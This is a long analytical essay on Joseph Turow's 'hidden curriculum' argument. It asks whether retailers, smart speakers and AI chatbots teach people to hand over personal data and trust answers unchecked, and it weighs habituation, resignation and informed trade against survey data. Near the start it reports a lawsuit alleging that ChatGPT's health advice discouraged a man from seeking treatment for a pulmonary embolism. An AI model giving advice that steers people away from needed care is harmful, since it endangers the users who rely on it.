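# Do AI assistants teach people to hand over personal data and trust answers unchecked? Turow's hidden curriculum, from shops to chatbots

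## What a hidden curriculum is, and what would show that AI assistants have one

A hidden curriculum is what people learn from an institution's routines without anyone stating it as a lesson. The term comes from research on schools, where children are taught arithmetic but also learn to wait and obey by lining up and raising their hands. In 2016 the communication scholar Joseph Turow applied it to shops, arguing that they were getting customers to treat giving up personal information as a natural part of life. For AI assistants such as ChatGPT, programs that answer typed questions in conversation, the question is whether people who use them every day learn to confide personal information in them, and also to accept their answers without checking.

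Suppose a woman has had an ache in her side for three days and asks a chatbot what it might be. To get a better answer, she adds that she is 52, she takes tablets for high blood pressure and her father had kidney stones. The chatbot suggests a pulled muscle and a few days' rest, so she rests. Telling the system these personal details is disclosure, which is different from being observed by it. Adopting the answer because the system gave it is deference. She has skipped verification, which would mean checking the answer against something other than the chatbot.

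KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. Of those, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Among people who had asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42% did not necessarily trust the answer unchecked, since many aches pass and there are other ways to check. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey in June 2026, reports that a quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism and alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting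 treatment and nearly killed him.

Still, none of this shows that anyone *learned* the behaviour from chatbots. The woman with the ache might have done the same the first time she used one.

### The idea in education

The educational psychologist Philip Jackson named the hidden curriculum in *Life in Classrooms* (1968). His chapter *The Daily Grind* starts with how much time children spend in school. An American child with good attendance spends about 1,000 hours a year there, and about 7,000 before junior high, in a room where the seats, the rules and the order of the day hardly vary. To spend as many hours in church, an adult would have to stay all day every Sunday for more than 24 years.

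Jackson sorted what children have to cope with at school under three words: crowds, praise and power. Because classrooms are crowded, children wait in line for the one drinking fountain or the one pair of big scissors, and some raise a hand and never get a turn. They learn to be patient and to give up on what they wanted. A teacher praises a pupil for a right answer but would scold the pupil for copying it from a neighbour, so the praise rewards working alone as well as getting the arithmetic right. The teacher also has power over the children, and most find that life goes well if they do what the teacher says. Some find ways round that power, by feigning interest or no longer caring about marks.

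Each of these events is trivial alone, but Jackson's argument rests on how often they recur and how little anyone notices them. He observed that pupils and teachers stop seeing and smelling the classroom until they come back one evening or in the summer and it looks strange. An argument about chatbots can also rely on repetition and inattention, but not on compulsion, to which Jackson gave equal weight, because children have to be in school and most people can close the app.

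Scholars disagree about whose purposes such lessons serve. Jackson attributed much of the waiting to thirty children sharing a small space and a timetable, and thought some controls were clearly necessary. Conflict theorists, sociologists who explain institutions by the unequal power of social groups, argue that schools help to maintain class inequality by teaching subordinate groups that they are inferior. EBSCO, a company that supplies reference databases to libraries, cautions in its overview that much of the supporting research can be read in other ways. *Confronting the Hidden Curriculum*, a review article from the State University of New York at Buffalo, describes how people increasingly treat the hidden curriculum as a toolkit of unwritten rules that students do well to master. Both views could be true of the woman with the ache, since knowing which details to give a chatbot is a useful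 skill for her even if others also profit from it.

In *What Should We Do with a Hidden Curriculum When We Find One?*, the philosopher Jane Roland Martin (1976) examines what calling a curriculum "hidden" implies. She begins by limiting a curriculum to "learning states". A learning state is a state such as believing, valuing or being able to do something, together with its object, as in believing that 2 + 3 = 5. A hospital may cause traffic jams and a swimming class may cause earaches, but these don't count because nobody learns them. Learning states can arise anywhere, and Martin names IBM and the local gas station as well as schools.

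For Martin, a lesson can be hidden from some people and not others, as when teachers know about it but their pupils don't. It stops being hidden once the learners notice it, or once someone acknowledges it so openly that they easily could. She also distinguishes two cases that critics of schools had confused. Something can be hidden because no one has found it, like a cure for cancer, or because someone put it out of sight, like the penny in a children's game. She argues that it makes no sense to blame a conspiracy for lessons that one also calls unintended by-products. But researchers had not settled the facts about intent, so her definition covers both cases. A setting's hidden curriculum consists of what people learn there that is either unintended, or intended but not openly acknowledged to them, unless they are aware of it anyway.

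By this definition, AI assistants could have a hidden curriculum that no company intended. Intent still matters for getting rid of it, because small changes to a routine will do little if someone means to teach the lesson.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A year later, the woman might type in her age, the tablets she takes and her family history without hesitating. An onlooker would say that she has got used to it, which could mean at least four things.

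She may have undergone habituation, the weakening of a response, such as unease or attention, after repeated exposure to the same thing. At first she felt slightly reluctant to mention her father's illness, but by the fortieth conversation she no longer did. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from a 2009 revision by Rankin and colleagues, excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles. Habituation is recognisable because the response recovers at least partly if the stimulus stays away for a while (*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*), and because a strong new stimulus can bring it back (*Learning in Plants*, a paper on the mimosa).

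In habit formation, a person repeats an action in response to a cue until the cue triggers it with little thought. For example, a man who first listed his medicines when he asked about his heart now starts every conversation with the list, even when he is asking about a wine stain. Despite the similar name, habituation is the loss of a response rather than the gain of one.

Resignation means wanting control over one's data while believing that control is out of reach. For example, someone with diabetes might upload blood results, dislike doing it, and reason that insurers and advertisers must already have the information. In KFF's poll, 65% of the people who had uploaded medical information said they were concerned about its privacy. That fits resignation but does not establish it, because a person can worry about a risk and still think it worth taking.

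The last possibility is that the person makes an informed trade, understanding roughly what will happen to the data and judging the answer to be worth it. An uninsured woman might read how the company stores conversations, compare that with the price of an appointment, and upload her scan report. KFF found that 32% of AI health users with household incomes under $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI. Such a trade may be a poor one forced by a lack of alternatives, but it doesn't require repeated use, so she could make it on the first day.

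All four produce the same upload. They come apart when something changes, and the definitions suggest roughly the following predictions.

| | Months away from chatbots, same terms | The company announces worse terms | A deletion control that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Unease returns and sharing may dip | Little change unless the news is startling | Little use, since little unease prompts it |
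| Habit formation | Sharing resumes when the old cue returns | Sharing continues for a time, even against the person's wishes | Little use until something interrupts the routine |
| Resignation | No change | More dislike, much the same sharing | Ready use, once the person believes in it |
| Informed trade | No change | Sharing falls if the bargain no longer pays | Use if the protection is worth the trouble |

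A data leak in the news would be a poor experiment because it would jolt a habituated user and also give a trading user a good reason to stop. A quiet break would distinguish the two more clearly. One person can also move between rows. A trade that made sense in the first week may continue as a habit long after the terms have changed, and this is probably the most common way that a sensible choice stops being deliberate.

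### Five tests

The evidence on AI assistants comes from surveys, usage records and experiments that were meant to answer different questions. We can compare them using five tests.

1. The same person's behaviour changes with repeated use. A comparison of users with non-users cannot show this. In KFF's March poll 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to give reliable health information, against 18% of people who had not. Use may have built the trust, or trusting people may have been the ones to try it. Growth in the population does not settle the matter either. A later poll by KFF (2026) found that monthly use of AI for health information rose from about 17% of adults in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, which new users alone could explain. Researchers have to follow individuals, and ideally assign them at random to more or less use. Even then the chatbots improve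 in the meantime, so growing trust may reflect a better product.

2. The person's view of what is acceptable changes. People can share more and disapprove as much as ever, which is what resignation looks like. The test calls for asking the same person, before and after, whether it is all right for a company to hold a stranger's medical history, or whether a sensible adult would act on a chatbot's word alone.

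3. The lesson is not announced. This is Martin's condition, and it is harder to apply than it looks. KFF notes that several technology companies now promote health tools to which users can connect their medical records. "Upload your records here" is an open invitation, so learning to do that is not hidden. A general sense that one tells such systems everything might be. A privacy notice does not settle it, since a notice that discloses what a company does with data need not acknowledge what its users are learning.

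4. The behaviour goes beyond what the person would endorse if informed. Martin's definition has no such requirement. One of her examples is a boy who comes to appreciate good art because his teacher hung Picasso prints to brighten the room, and nobody would want to cure him of it. The test is there to separate harmless lessons from the kind people would object to. In practice it means telling users where their data goes, or how often the answers are wrong, and then seeing whether they carry on. Asking them after something has gone badly is less use, since hindsight colours the answer.

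5. It carries over to other settings. Jackson thought children probably developed strategies in class that had a bearing on other places and later years. Habituation gives no guarantee of that. It can spread to similar stimuli, but Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that it is sometimes specific to the context in which it arose. Someone at ease with one chatbot may stay guarded with another, or with an insurer's form. The influence can also run the other way, since people may bring to chatbots what shops and social media taught them. Martin made the same point about schools, whose lessons in docility and competition owed something to families, churches and employers.

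Any unannounced change that a person picks up through use counts as a hidden curriculum in Martin's sense. Turow's claim is about what people come to regard as natural, so it also requires a change in what they consider acceptable. Evidence that the change carries over to other settings would make his claim much stronger. Whether anyone should mind the change depends mostly on whether people would endorse it if they knew about it.

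Disclosure and deference need to be tested separately, because people can do either without the other. Someone might tell a chatbot everything and still check its answer with a pharmacist. Disclosure should be judged by where the information goes and whether the answer required it. Deference should be judged by calibration, which is how closely a person's reliance on a source matches how often that source is right. Someone who stops checking a source that is nearly always right may have learned that it is reliable. Disclosure can also affect how much deference is justified. The details of the woman's age and tablets may have made the reply more accurate, and if so, she had more reason to rely on it.

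Even deference alone is hard to measure. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read, and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. These users would seem credulous if a study measured only whether they checked the information, but cautious if it measured only whether they followed the advice. The sample of 63 is too small to rely on heavily, but the pattern is a reason to record both, preferably with answers that the researchers know are wrong and the participants can check.

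## Turow's argument: loyalty programmes, store tracking and smart speakers

Joseph Turow, who has studied the advertising industry for about thirty years, bases his argument about shops on the history of pricing. American peddlers once charged each customer whatever they thought they could get. Then, for about a century, most people could shop where everyone saw the same price. Turow thinks retailers are now using computers to return to something like the peddlers' practice, and that they need their customers to get used to it.

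### From peddlers to tracked shoppers

Turow (2016), in *Digital inequalities in the aisles*, recounts that before the 1840s, peddlers and small merchants decided what to show a customer and what to charge based on what they thought of the person. Customers who kept coming back could expect decent goods and good treatment in return. Then department stores, and later chain stores and supermarkets, published set prices and put their whole stock on view. Quakers ran many of these businesses and thought it immoral to charge people differently for the same thing.

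For some years physical shops paid little attention to the internet. In the late 1990s Macy's described its website as a place for people who didn't like going to Macy's. In a 2016 interview with Waddell, *Incessant Consumer Surveillance Is Leaking Into Physical Stores*, Turow said this attitude changed in the weeks before Christmas 2011. Amazon invited people to go into other companies' shops, scan anything they liked with their phones and buy it from Amazon at 5% below Amazon's own price. The offer took sales from the shops, and the scans gave Amazon a national record of its rivals' prices. Target removed Amazon's products from its shelves. Retailers concluded that they had to know the customer in the aisle as well as Amazon knew a visitor to its site. About 90% of purchases still took place in physical shops, so they had a lot to protect.

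Turow's 2017 book *The Aisles Have Eyes* begins at a trade conference in Manhattan in August 2015. An executive from a large digital advertising agency was discussing the risk that shoppers would object to beacons, small devices that detect a customer's phone. He advised treating shoppers like the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats slowly. Nobody in the audience objected to this advice, though Turow notes that scientists dispute the frog story. Turow thinks the image fits the whole industry. For shops to survive, he writes, shoppers will have to learn slowly to accept the tracking, and even to welcome it.

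This is the hidden curriculum of the 2016 essay, in which Turow says that retailing teaches people "what they have to give up" to get along in this century. He connects it to the "social imaginary", the philosopher Charles Taylor's term for a society's shared sense of how the world works and what is normal. Turow told Waddell that shopping is a "training ground", because people who get used to giving up data in a store will get used to doing it everywhere. He gave himself as an example, having avoided Global Entry, a US border programme that scans travellers' faces and hands, for years before he joined.

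Turow is less consistent about whether anyone means to teach this. In the essay, he says the retail industry works tirelessly to convince Americans that offering up information is natural. A year later, in the radio interview *'Aisles Have Eyes' Warns That Brick-And-Mortar Stores Are Watching You*, he told Gross that retailers were training people "whether they know it or not". Jane Roland Martin's definition of a hidden curriculum includes both intended and unintended teaching.

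### How a loyalty programme could teach

Suppose a man with a baby shops at the same supermarket every Saturday. He joins its loyalty programme to avoid higher prices. In *You'll never shop alone again*, Turow told Selinger that people who refuse such cards and apps often pay a fair amount more. The app asks to use his location, and he taps yes to get to the coupons.

From then on the father identifies himself at every visit, and in exchange he gets money off nappies. When he scans the card at the till, the supermarket can add that day's purchases to all his earlier ones, even if it knows him only as a card number. Turow told Gross that, as far as he knew, one big drugstore chain kept about 52 weeks of a customer's shopping history. Retailers call these schemes "loyalty programmes" among themselves and "rewards" when they talk to customers. Turow thinks retailers mainly want the data.

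Turow describes how retailers also estimate a customer's "lifetime value", where a lifetime typically means five years. They combine the customer's purchases with information bought from data firms, for instance about income and family. The estimate affects which offers the customer gets. In one of the book's scenarios, a supermarket uses formulas to estimate which discounts will leave a shopper feeling good while getting him to spend at least 10% more than on his last big shop. The woman next to him in the nappy aisle may get no discounts, even if she is running the same app.

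Shoppers might learn something when they notice the difference. In another of Turow's scenarios, someone from a poorer neighbourhood visits the chain supermarket only occasionally. At the checkout she sees other people getting good deals on products she would like to try, while she has to pay full price. She wonders whether telling the app more about herself would help, but she doesn't know how. The 2016 essay predicts that shoppers like her will learn that getting on a merchant's good side means "opening spigots" to their personal information. Some people had already told Turow they planned to change their behaviour to earn more points and better discounts.

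The rest of the argument depends on this last step, which is shaky. To conclude that sharing data gets them better offers, shoppers have to find out what other people are getting and guess why. But the offers arrive privately on each person's phone, and the formulas behind them are secret.

Being open with a shop also doesn't always earn a customer the best discounts. Several companies, which asked Turow not to name them, told him that they send better coupons to customers who seem to be drifting away, because they expect loyal ones to stay anyway. Savirimuthu (2017), in *Book review*, quotes a passage from the book with the same reasoning, that a company has no reason to offer lower prices to customers who are already loyal. If the father worked this out, he would do better to shop somewhere else for a month. Turow also describes online shoppers who have learned to bargain by holding back,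 putting things in a basket and then waiting a couple of days for the company to offer a discount. The same system of rewards can therefore teach one customer to be open and another to be cagey, and the way it works doesn't show which lesson is more common.

### Tracking that shoppers do not see

At least the father knows that he has a loyalty card. Much of the tracking that Turow describes is harder to notice.

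Beacons are Bluetooth devices that a shop places around the building. When a phone with a suitable app comes near one, the app reports the phone's location. The retailer's computers then look up the customer's profile and can send a coupon for whatever is on the nearest shelf. The app doesn't have to belong to the shop. A company called InMarket had put its software into many other firms' apps, and Turow told Waddell that most apps could activate by themselves. A customer who saved a coupon to the phone's digital wallet could get a reminder on walking into the store, and the retailer could change the saved coupon's value. People in the industry also told Turow about plans to message shoppers who looked at a product but didn't buy it, such as someone who spent four or five minutes looking at lawnmowers and then left.

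In all this, the store observes shoppers, who disclose nothing themselves. It also fits poorly with the frog analogy, because people who never notice a beacon have no unease that could wear off. When Nordstrom, a department store chain, put up signs telling customers that it was watching them, Turow says there was "a kind of mini-revolt" and the company had to pull back. Those customers had been calm because they didn't know about the tracking, not because they had got used to it.

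Turow replies, in effect, that stores are beginning to believe the phone solves this problem. They think people feel close to their phones, so a well-chosen offer sent there may seem less creepy than a camera in the ceiling, and Turow adds, "That's the idea, anyway."

Turow retells a well-known story about Target's predictions from the New York Times. Charles Duhigg reported there in February 2012 that a Target statistician had found a way to estimate from purchases which customers were pregnant. According to the article, a man went to a Target near Minneapolis to complain that his daughter, who was still at school, was getting coupons for baby clothes and cots. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had since learned she was pregnant. In Turow's shorter version, the father learned of the pregnancy only because of the mailing.

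There are good reasons to be careful with this story. Duhigg heard it from an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and Target told him that almost all of the statements he had sent it for comment were inaccurate, without addressing them individually. Even if the conversation happened as he described it, it doesn't show that the statistician's formula picked out the girl, because a company that posts baby coupons to enough households will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance. Tim Harford noted in the Financial Times in 2014 that nobody tells stories about the women who got the coupons and weren't pregnant.

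Duhigg also reports that Target found women might be uneasy if it showed how much it knew about them, so it made the baby offers look random by placing them next to things like lawnmowers. That would keep shoppers from noticing the prediction, which is almost the opposite of getting them used to it.

### Smart speakers

A smart speaker is harder to overlook, because its owner talks to it. Turow's next book, *The Voice Catchers* (2021), is about companies that make voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, or that analyse callers' voices for call centres. A person's voice may reveal things that their words do not, including their mood and health, and Turow worries that marketers will use it to build profiles.

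Borchers (2022), a media researcher who reviewed the book, picks out four concepts in it. The "spiral of personalisation" is marketers' belief that they should make advertising more personal as it loses its effect. Each turn requires more intimate data, so the industry moves from what people buy to how they sound. "Seductive surveillance", a term Turow borrows from Troullinou's 2017 doctoral thesis on smartphones, means getting people to adopt a data-collecting device by stressing how convenient and pleasant it is. Habituation means making the device a vital part of everyday life. Finally, Turow treats resignation as something companies bring about by systematically discouraging people from fighting back.

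All four describe what companies do, but two of them share a name with something that happens in the customer, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. Turow told Scott (2021), in *Smart devices are listening to more than our words*, that some people had four or five of these devices at home and that builders were putting them into the walls of new houses. That is habituation in his sense. But a family whose lights respond to a speaker in the wall will use it every day whether or not they still feel uneasy about it.

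The same interview suggests how far the technology lagged behind the ambition. An Amazon patent describes a user who coughs while telling the speaker that she is hungry. The speaker suggests chicken soup and then offers to sell her cough drops. Stephanie Hughes, a producer on the programme, tested this by telling Alexa, "I could use some cough drops." Alexa recited Wikipedia's definition of a throat lozenge. It gave her links to buy cough drops only when she asked for them specifically.

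A change Amazon made in 2025 illustrates the four concepts fairly well. A few Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn a spoken request into text inside the house and send Amazon only the text. In March Amazon emailed the people who used the setting to say that it would be dropped on 28 March. From then on their recordings would go to Amazon's servers, where the company would delete them after processing unless the customer chose otherwise. Amazon said it was making the change because new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud.

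A woman might have turned the setting on because she disliked the idea of a company having recordings of her kitchen. By 2025 she might have used the speaker for years to set timers and turn off the lights, which is habituation in Turow's sense. The offer of a cleverer Alexa was a form of seduction. The setting was being removed, and she could either accept that or stop talking to the speaker. If she shrugged and kept using it, that would be resignation.

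The example also shows the risk of reading too much into a company's behaviour. Large AI models need more computing power than a cheap speaker has, so Amazon had a reason other than wearing people down. It also announced the change rather than hiding it. And the email doesn't record how the woman reacted. She might have unplugged the speaker, or decided that deletion after processing was good enough, which would be an informed trade. To find out how customers responded, someone would have to compare how much those affected talked to their speakers before and after 28 March, and ask them how they felt about the change.

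Smart speakers were also awkward for advertisers because a spoken reply usually gives one answer at a time, while a page of search results has room for several sponsored links. Borchers reports that marketers responded by trying to get their products into the answer itself. Chatbot companies now have to consider this practice as they bring in advertising.

### Why don't people revolt?

Turow's *The Problem with Personalization*, published in June 2026, extends the history back to ancient advertising and forward to generative AI. According to the publisher's summary, advertisers use predictive AI to discover people's "hot buttons" and generative AI to push them. The loyalty programme mostly varied the product and the discount, but a company with generative AI can vary the whole advertisement, including the faces and voices in it.

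Wolfbridge (2026), in *A Chilling Conversation*, introduces the book with an invented example. Two colleagues leave the office late and tired. McDonald's has bought the advertising space on their way home and shows each of them a different advertisement for the same burger. The older colleague sees the Happy Meal toys of their childhood, because they recently liked a nostalgic post on Instagram. The younger one sees a virtual woman whose features resemble those of the streamers they watch most.

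In *The Aisles Have Eyes*, the main losers were shoppers who got worse prices and service because of a score. In the later book, Turow is more concerned that people will stop having much in common, particularly if advertisers go on to support news and entertainment tailored to each person. That could happen even if nobody learned anything about giving up data. The later book's last chapter, "Why Don't People Revolt?", comes closest to the hidden curriculum.

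Turow has offered several answers to that question. One is that companies introduce the changes slowly, as in the frog analogy. Another, which he gave to Waddell, is that companies obfuscate, leading people to think that things work one way while a great deal of other tracking goes on out of sight. He gave a third in a 2016 interview, Annenberg School for Communication's *Privacy in the Era of Big Data*. Drawing on his group's national surveys, he said that Americans don't think the benefits are worth the data they give up, but feel powerless to do anything about it. He admitted to feeling resigned himself.

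These claims may each be true of different people, but they cannot easily be true of the same person at the same time. Someone who doesn't know about the tracking has not come to accept it. The hidden curriculum is supposed to teach people to see tracking as natural, and a person who hates it and feels powerless has not learned that. At most, that person has learned that objecting is useless, which is perhaps a worse lesson.

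Turow could answer that the lesson takes a generation to learn. He told Gross that people were learning to give up data and predicted that "maybe, over time" they would accept it as natural. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Turow's 'Aisles Have Eyes'* says the book warns of children and grandchildren who will grow up believing that shoppers want to be tracked. That would reconcile the two claims, since parents would give in and children who had never known anything else would take tracking for granted. But Turow reported that young adults differed little from older ones when his surveys asked about privacy policies and regulation, so the generation expected to find tracking normal had not appeared by 2016.

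### What trade sources can show

Turow's shop research rests largely on trade publications, industry meetings and interviews with retail executives. These sources are excellent for learning what companies intend, and a survey of shoppers would not have uncovered the remark about the frog. But an executive who says customers will come to welcome tracking is making a prediction, often about a product the executive's company hopes to sell.

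Some of these predictions were bad. At the same 2015 conference, Brandon Fischer of the consultancy GroupM Next said that by 2028 half of all Americans would have implants that communicated with shops as they walked down the aisles. Again nobody protested. Turow was sceptical of the forecast, but Kirkus Reviews (2016) repeated it in its review of his book, saying that "half of all Americans are expected" to have the implants. With 2028 a little over a year away, shoppers do not have them. An industry can greatly overestimate what people will put up with, as this one did.

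Patents have a similar weakness as evidence. Kang (2021), in a review of *The Voice Catchers*, notes that Turow built a fictional story out of scenarios in companies' patents, although a patent attorney he interviewed had told him that firms sometimes patent a device they will never make, to stop others making it. Kang thinks Turow accepts too readily that the technology will do what the industry hopes. He also asks what is "differently bad" about listening to voices, compared with the surveillance that already existed, which is a fair question about chatbots too.

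Borchers also found some of the scenarios far-fetched. But he remembered thinking the same about *The Daily You*, Turow's 2011 book on online advertising, and much of what it predicted had since come true. So Turow's record of predicting what companies will do is better than the implant scenario might suggest. Both he and his critics have less evidence for their claims about what shoppers feel.

Several reviewers suspect that shoppers simply like the results. Rose (2017), in *Confronting the End of Privacy*, says people don't want companies to know too much about them but "kind of like the personalization". De Maria (2018), in *The Aisles Have Eyes*, a review that shares the book's title, asks who wouldn't want to hear about a bargain or get royal treatment in a shop. Savirimuthu thinks Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is a better image than the frog, because the appetite for discounts distracts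 people from what is happening.

The two images suggest different remedies. The frog stays in the pot only because the water warms too slowly for it to notice, whereas Huxley's citizens are enjoying themselves, and telling them the facts might change nothing. If Savirimuthu is right, shoppers are making a trade, possibly a careless one, and a higher price for their data would do more than a warning label. Turow would reply that it isn't much of a trade when one side doesn't know the terms. In another interview, he described how a hotel chain had invited him to choose his room in its app and skip the check-in desk. He read the privacy policy, found that the company claimed the right to follow his movements around the hotel and the city and to buy and trade information about him, and decided that saving five minutes wasn't worth it. Most people don't read the policy, so their acceptance of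 such an offer is weak evidence that they would endorse its terms.

Turow's argument best meets the condition that the lesson is unannounced. When a company presents a scheme as a reward for loyalty but mainly wants data, the scheme closely fits Martin's description. His evidence that individual shoppers change is anecdotal. He cites people who planned to earn more points and his own decision to join Global Entry. He also uses that decision as evidence that the lesson carries over from shops to other places, but he joined after years of studying surveillance, and the programme shortens airport queues.

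A retailer could test Turow's idea of a hidden curriculum fairly easily by offering a loyalty card to a random half of its new customers. A year later, researchers could ask both halves whether it would be all right for an insurer or a landlord to collect the same kind of information. The results would support Turow only if the cardholders were more accepting.

### What Turow would do about it

In 2016 Turow put most of his hope in public awareness of what retailers were doing. His essay calls on academics, journalists and advocates to explain retailers' practices, and then to name, praise and shame them. He wanted to reshape the hidden curriculum "towards pro-social goals", which suggests that he expected shops to keep teaching customers something. *The Aisles Have Eyes* adds that citizens have a right to know the specific data behind each targeted message or coupon. In interviews he proposed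 a legal requirement for transparent profiling. He and his colleagues had also urged the US Federal Trade Commission to stop websites and retailers from calling a policy a "privacy policy" if it didn't protect privacy, and suggested "How we use your information" as an alternative.

By 2021 Turow had become more severe, telling Scott that voice profiling should be banned from marketing altogether, though he acknowledged that research into whether a voice can reveal early Alzheimer's disease was important. Borchers thinks the book's five proposals for regulation more or less amount to prohibiting the use of voice data.

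The change makes sense if resignation is the problem. Explaining the data behind a coupon helps shoppers who don't know about it or who want to weigh the coupon against the privacy they give up. It does little for people who already dislike the arrangement but believe they can't escape it, and it may confirm their view. They need a control that works, or a rule that makes the control unnecessary. Borchers agrees that teaching consumers to defend themselves leads to an arms race they are unlikely to win against a billion-dollar industry, though he would have liked to read more about tactics.

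Turow advised Selinger's readers to look up the online price while in the shop and ask the cashier to match it, but he warned that this would stop working if competitors' pricing software settled on the same price.

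## What surveys say: do people accept data collection or give up on stopping it?

Turow's view that Americans feel powerless over their data comes from national surveys that he and his colleagues have run since 1999. Two of them, from 2015 and 2022, measured resignation directly. They show fairly convincingly that most people dislike how companies collect data about them. They are much weaker evidence about why people hand the data over anyway, or whether anything taught them to.

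### The 2015 survey

In 2015 marketers were telling policymakers that Americans knew they were trading information for discounts and were content to do so. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) tested this claim with a telephone survey of 1,506 adults who used the internet at least occasionally, conducted between 23 February and 15 March. The response rate was 10%, which was typical for a phone survey.

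Turow and his colleagues counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements, and 58% agreed with both. The first was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", which 84% agreed with, and the second was that they had "come to accept" having little control over it, which 65% agreed with. Interviewers read these out in random order with other statements so that people wouldn't notice the two belonged together.

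This measure is cruder than it sounds because nearly everyone wants control, so it mostly picks out the people who think they have little. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people would still have agreed with both (84% of 65%). The 58% is a reasonable estimate of how many people hold both views, but some of them may be bitter about their lack of control, and others may never have thought about it before the survey call.

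The same survey asked whether three kinds of exchange were fair, and 91% rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowing. That wording makes it hard to say yes, since people can't really agree to a trade they don't know about. But 55% also rejected the mildest statement, that a shop may use what it knows about a customer to build a picture that improves its service. Only 4% agreed with all three. By a looser measure, which averaged each person's answers, 21% believed in such trade-offs.

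### Who takes the supermarket discount?

The interviewers then asked people whether they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. Forty-three percent said they would, about twice the share who believed in trade-offs even by the looser measure.

Turow and colleagues conclude that many people appear to trade their data for benefits because they are resigned. They point out that 57% of the people who took the discount were resigned, while only 32% believed in trade-offs. But 58% of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more likely than anyone else to take the discount. The published percentages imply that about 42% of resigned people accepted it, compared with 44% of the others. Turow and colleagues acknowledge that they found no statistical relationship between resignation and acceptance. Belief in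 trade-offs predicted acceptance quite well, with a correlation of 0.56.

The survey refutes the marketers, because most people who took the discount did not think such exchanges were fair in general. But it doesn't show that they took it *because* they were resigned. Some resigned people may take the money because they expect the supermarket to get the data anyway, while others may refuse out of irritation, and these effects could cancel out.

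The interviewers also told people what the supermarket might work out from their shopping. Acceptance fell to 33% if it would infer whether they bought low-fat food, 21% if it would infer their family's health, and 19% if it would infer their race or ethnicity. This looks more like evidence for cost-benefit thinking than against it, as Turow and his colleagues take it to be, since fewer people accepted the discount when they would lose more privacy. The drop does show that many of those who first said yes hadn't considered what they were giving away.

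The most surprising result is that people who knew more about marketing and the law were more likely to be resigned, and were willing to let the supermarket infer more about them. We would expect the opposite if people gave up data out of ignorance. To measure knowledge, the survey asked each person to judge 13 statements true or false. Half the sample got six or fewer right, and 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission.

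Turow and his colleagues take this to mean that people who understand the system see that resistance is futile. That may be true of some, but willingness to give up data rose more steeply with knowledge among people who were not resigned, and they look rather like the informed traders marketers describe. The analysis adjusted for age, race and gender but not for education or income, so knowledge may also be a proxy for being well off and having less to fear from a profile.

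### The 2022 survey

*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated much of this with 2,014 adults in August and September 2022. Facebook paid for the survey through what the report calls an "unsolicited, unrestricted grant". The money doesn't seem to have softened the conclusions, since the researchers ask lawmakers to ban advertising targeted with personal data, Facebook's main source of revenue.

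This time there were 17 true-or-false statements, and 77% of people failed, getting nine or fewer right. Only one person earned an A. Some questions were about matters a shopper could safely ignore, such as whether any large cities had banned the police from using facial recognition. Others were more practical, and 82% of people did not know that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers. Some people also overestimated surveillance. 44% believed that some social media platforms listen to conversations through users' phones to sell them advertising, which the report says is false. Some of the helplessness in these surveys may therefore come from imagining more surveillance than there is.

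About 80% felt they had little control over what marketers could learn about them, and 74% were resigned by the two-statement test.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How people answered | By phone | 95% online |
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Think they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Resigned (agree with both) | 58% | 74% |
| Would take the supermarket discount | 43% | 47% |
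| Resigned, among those who would take it | 57% | 81% |
| Say a discount does not justify secret collection | 91% | 88% |
| The same, strongly | 77% | 64% |
| Say a shop should not build a picture of them to improve service | 55% | 61% |
| The same, strongly | 38% | 29% |

The rise from 58% to 74% is large, and at least some of it is probably real. But people may answer a web form differently from how they answer a stranger on the phone. The wording of the second statement may also have changed. The 2023 report gives it as "come to accept" in one place and "come to believe" in another, and people could easily believe they have little control without accepting it.

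Resignation was also now linked to taking the discount, which it had not been in 2015. The percentages imply that about half of the resigned people would take it, compared with about a third of the others. This fits Turow's explanation much better than the 2015 result did, but support from one survey out of two is not strong evidence.

### How a company could cultivate resignation

Between the two surveys, Draper and Turow (2019) argued in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that resignation is a rational response to being watched by companies, because it makes little sense for people to keep struggling for control they can't get. They added that routine corporate practices encourage this helplessness and that companies benefit from it.

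The two survey reports describe practices that could work this way. Suppose a woman wants to stop a shop from tracking her online. She starts with its privacy policy, but lawyers who write such policies for large companies have admitted to Turow that they don't write them for ordinary people to understand. Researchers once estimated that reading every policy a person comes across would take 25 days a year. She clears her cookies, the small files that identify her browser, but advertisers track her by other means. She tries to opt out, but the industry's scheme for doing so is complicated. She could give up her loyalty card, but she would pay more for groceries.

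After a few evenings of this she stops trying. If that is a lesson, she learned it by failing repeatedly, unlike the customer who is drawn into a loyalty programme by its rewards.

A company could make its customers resigned without intending to, for example by writing a long policy just to satisfy its lawyers. But *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), a paper on the users of self-driving cars, summarises the argument as one about "strategic corporate cultivation". Neither survey measured how many of these obstacles each person had met, which weakens the argument because we can't tell whether the people who had struggled most were the most resigned. An experiment could give half of a company's customers a working one-click opt-out and then measure whether they feel less helpless about other companies too.

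### Are people trading, or contradicting themselves?

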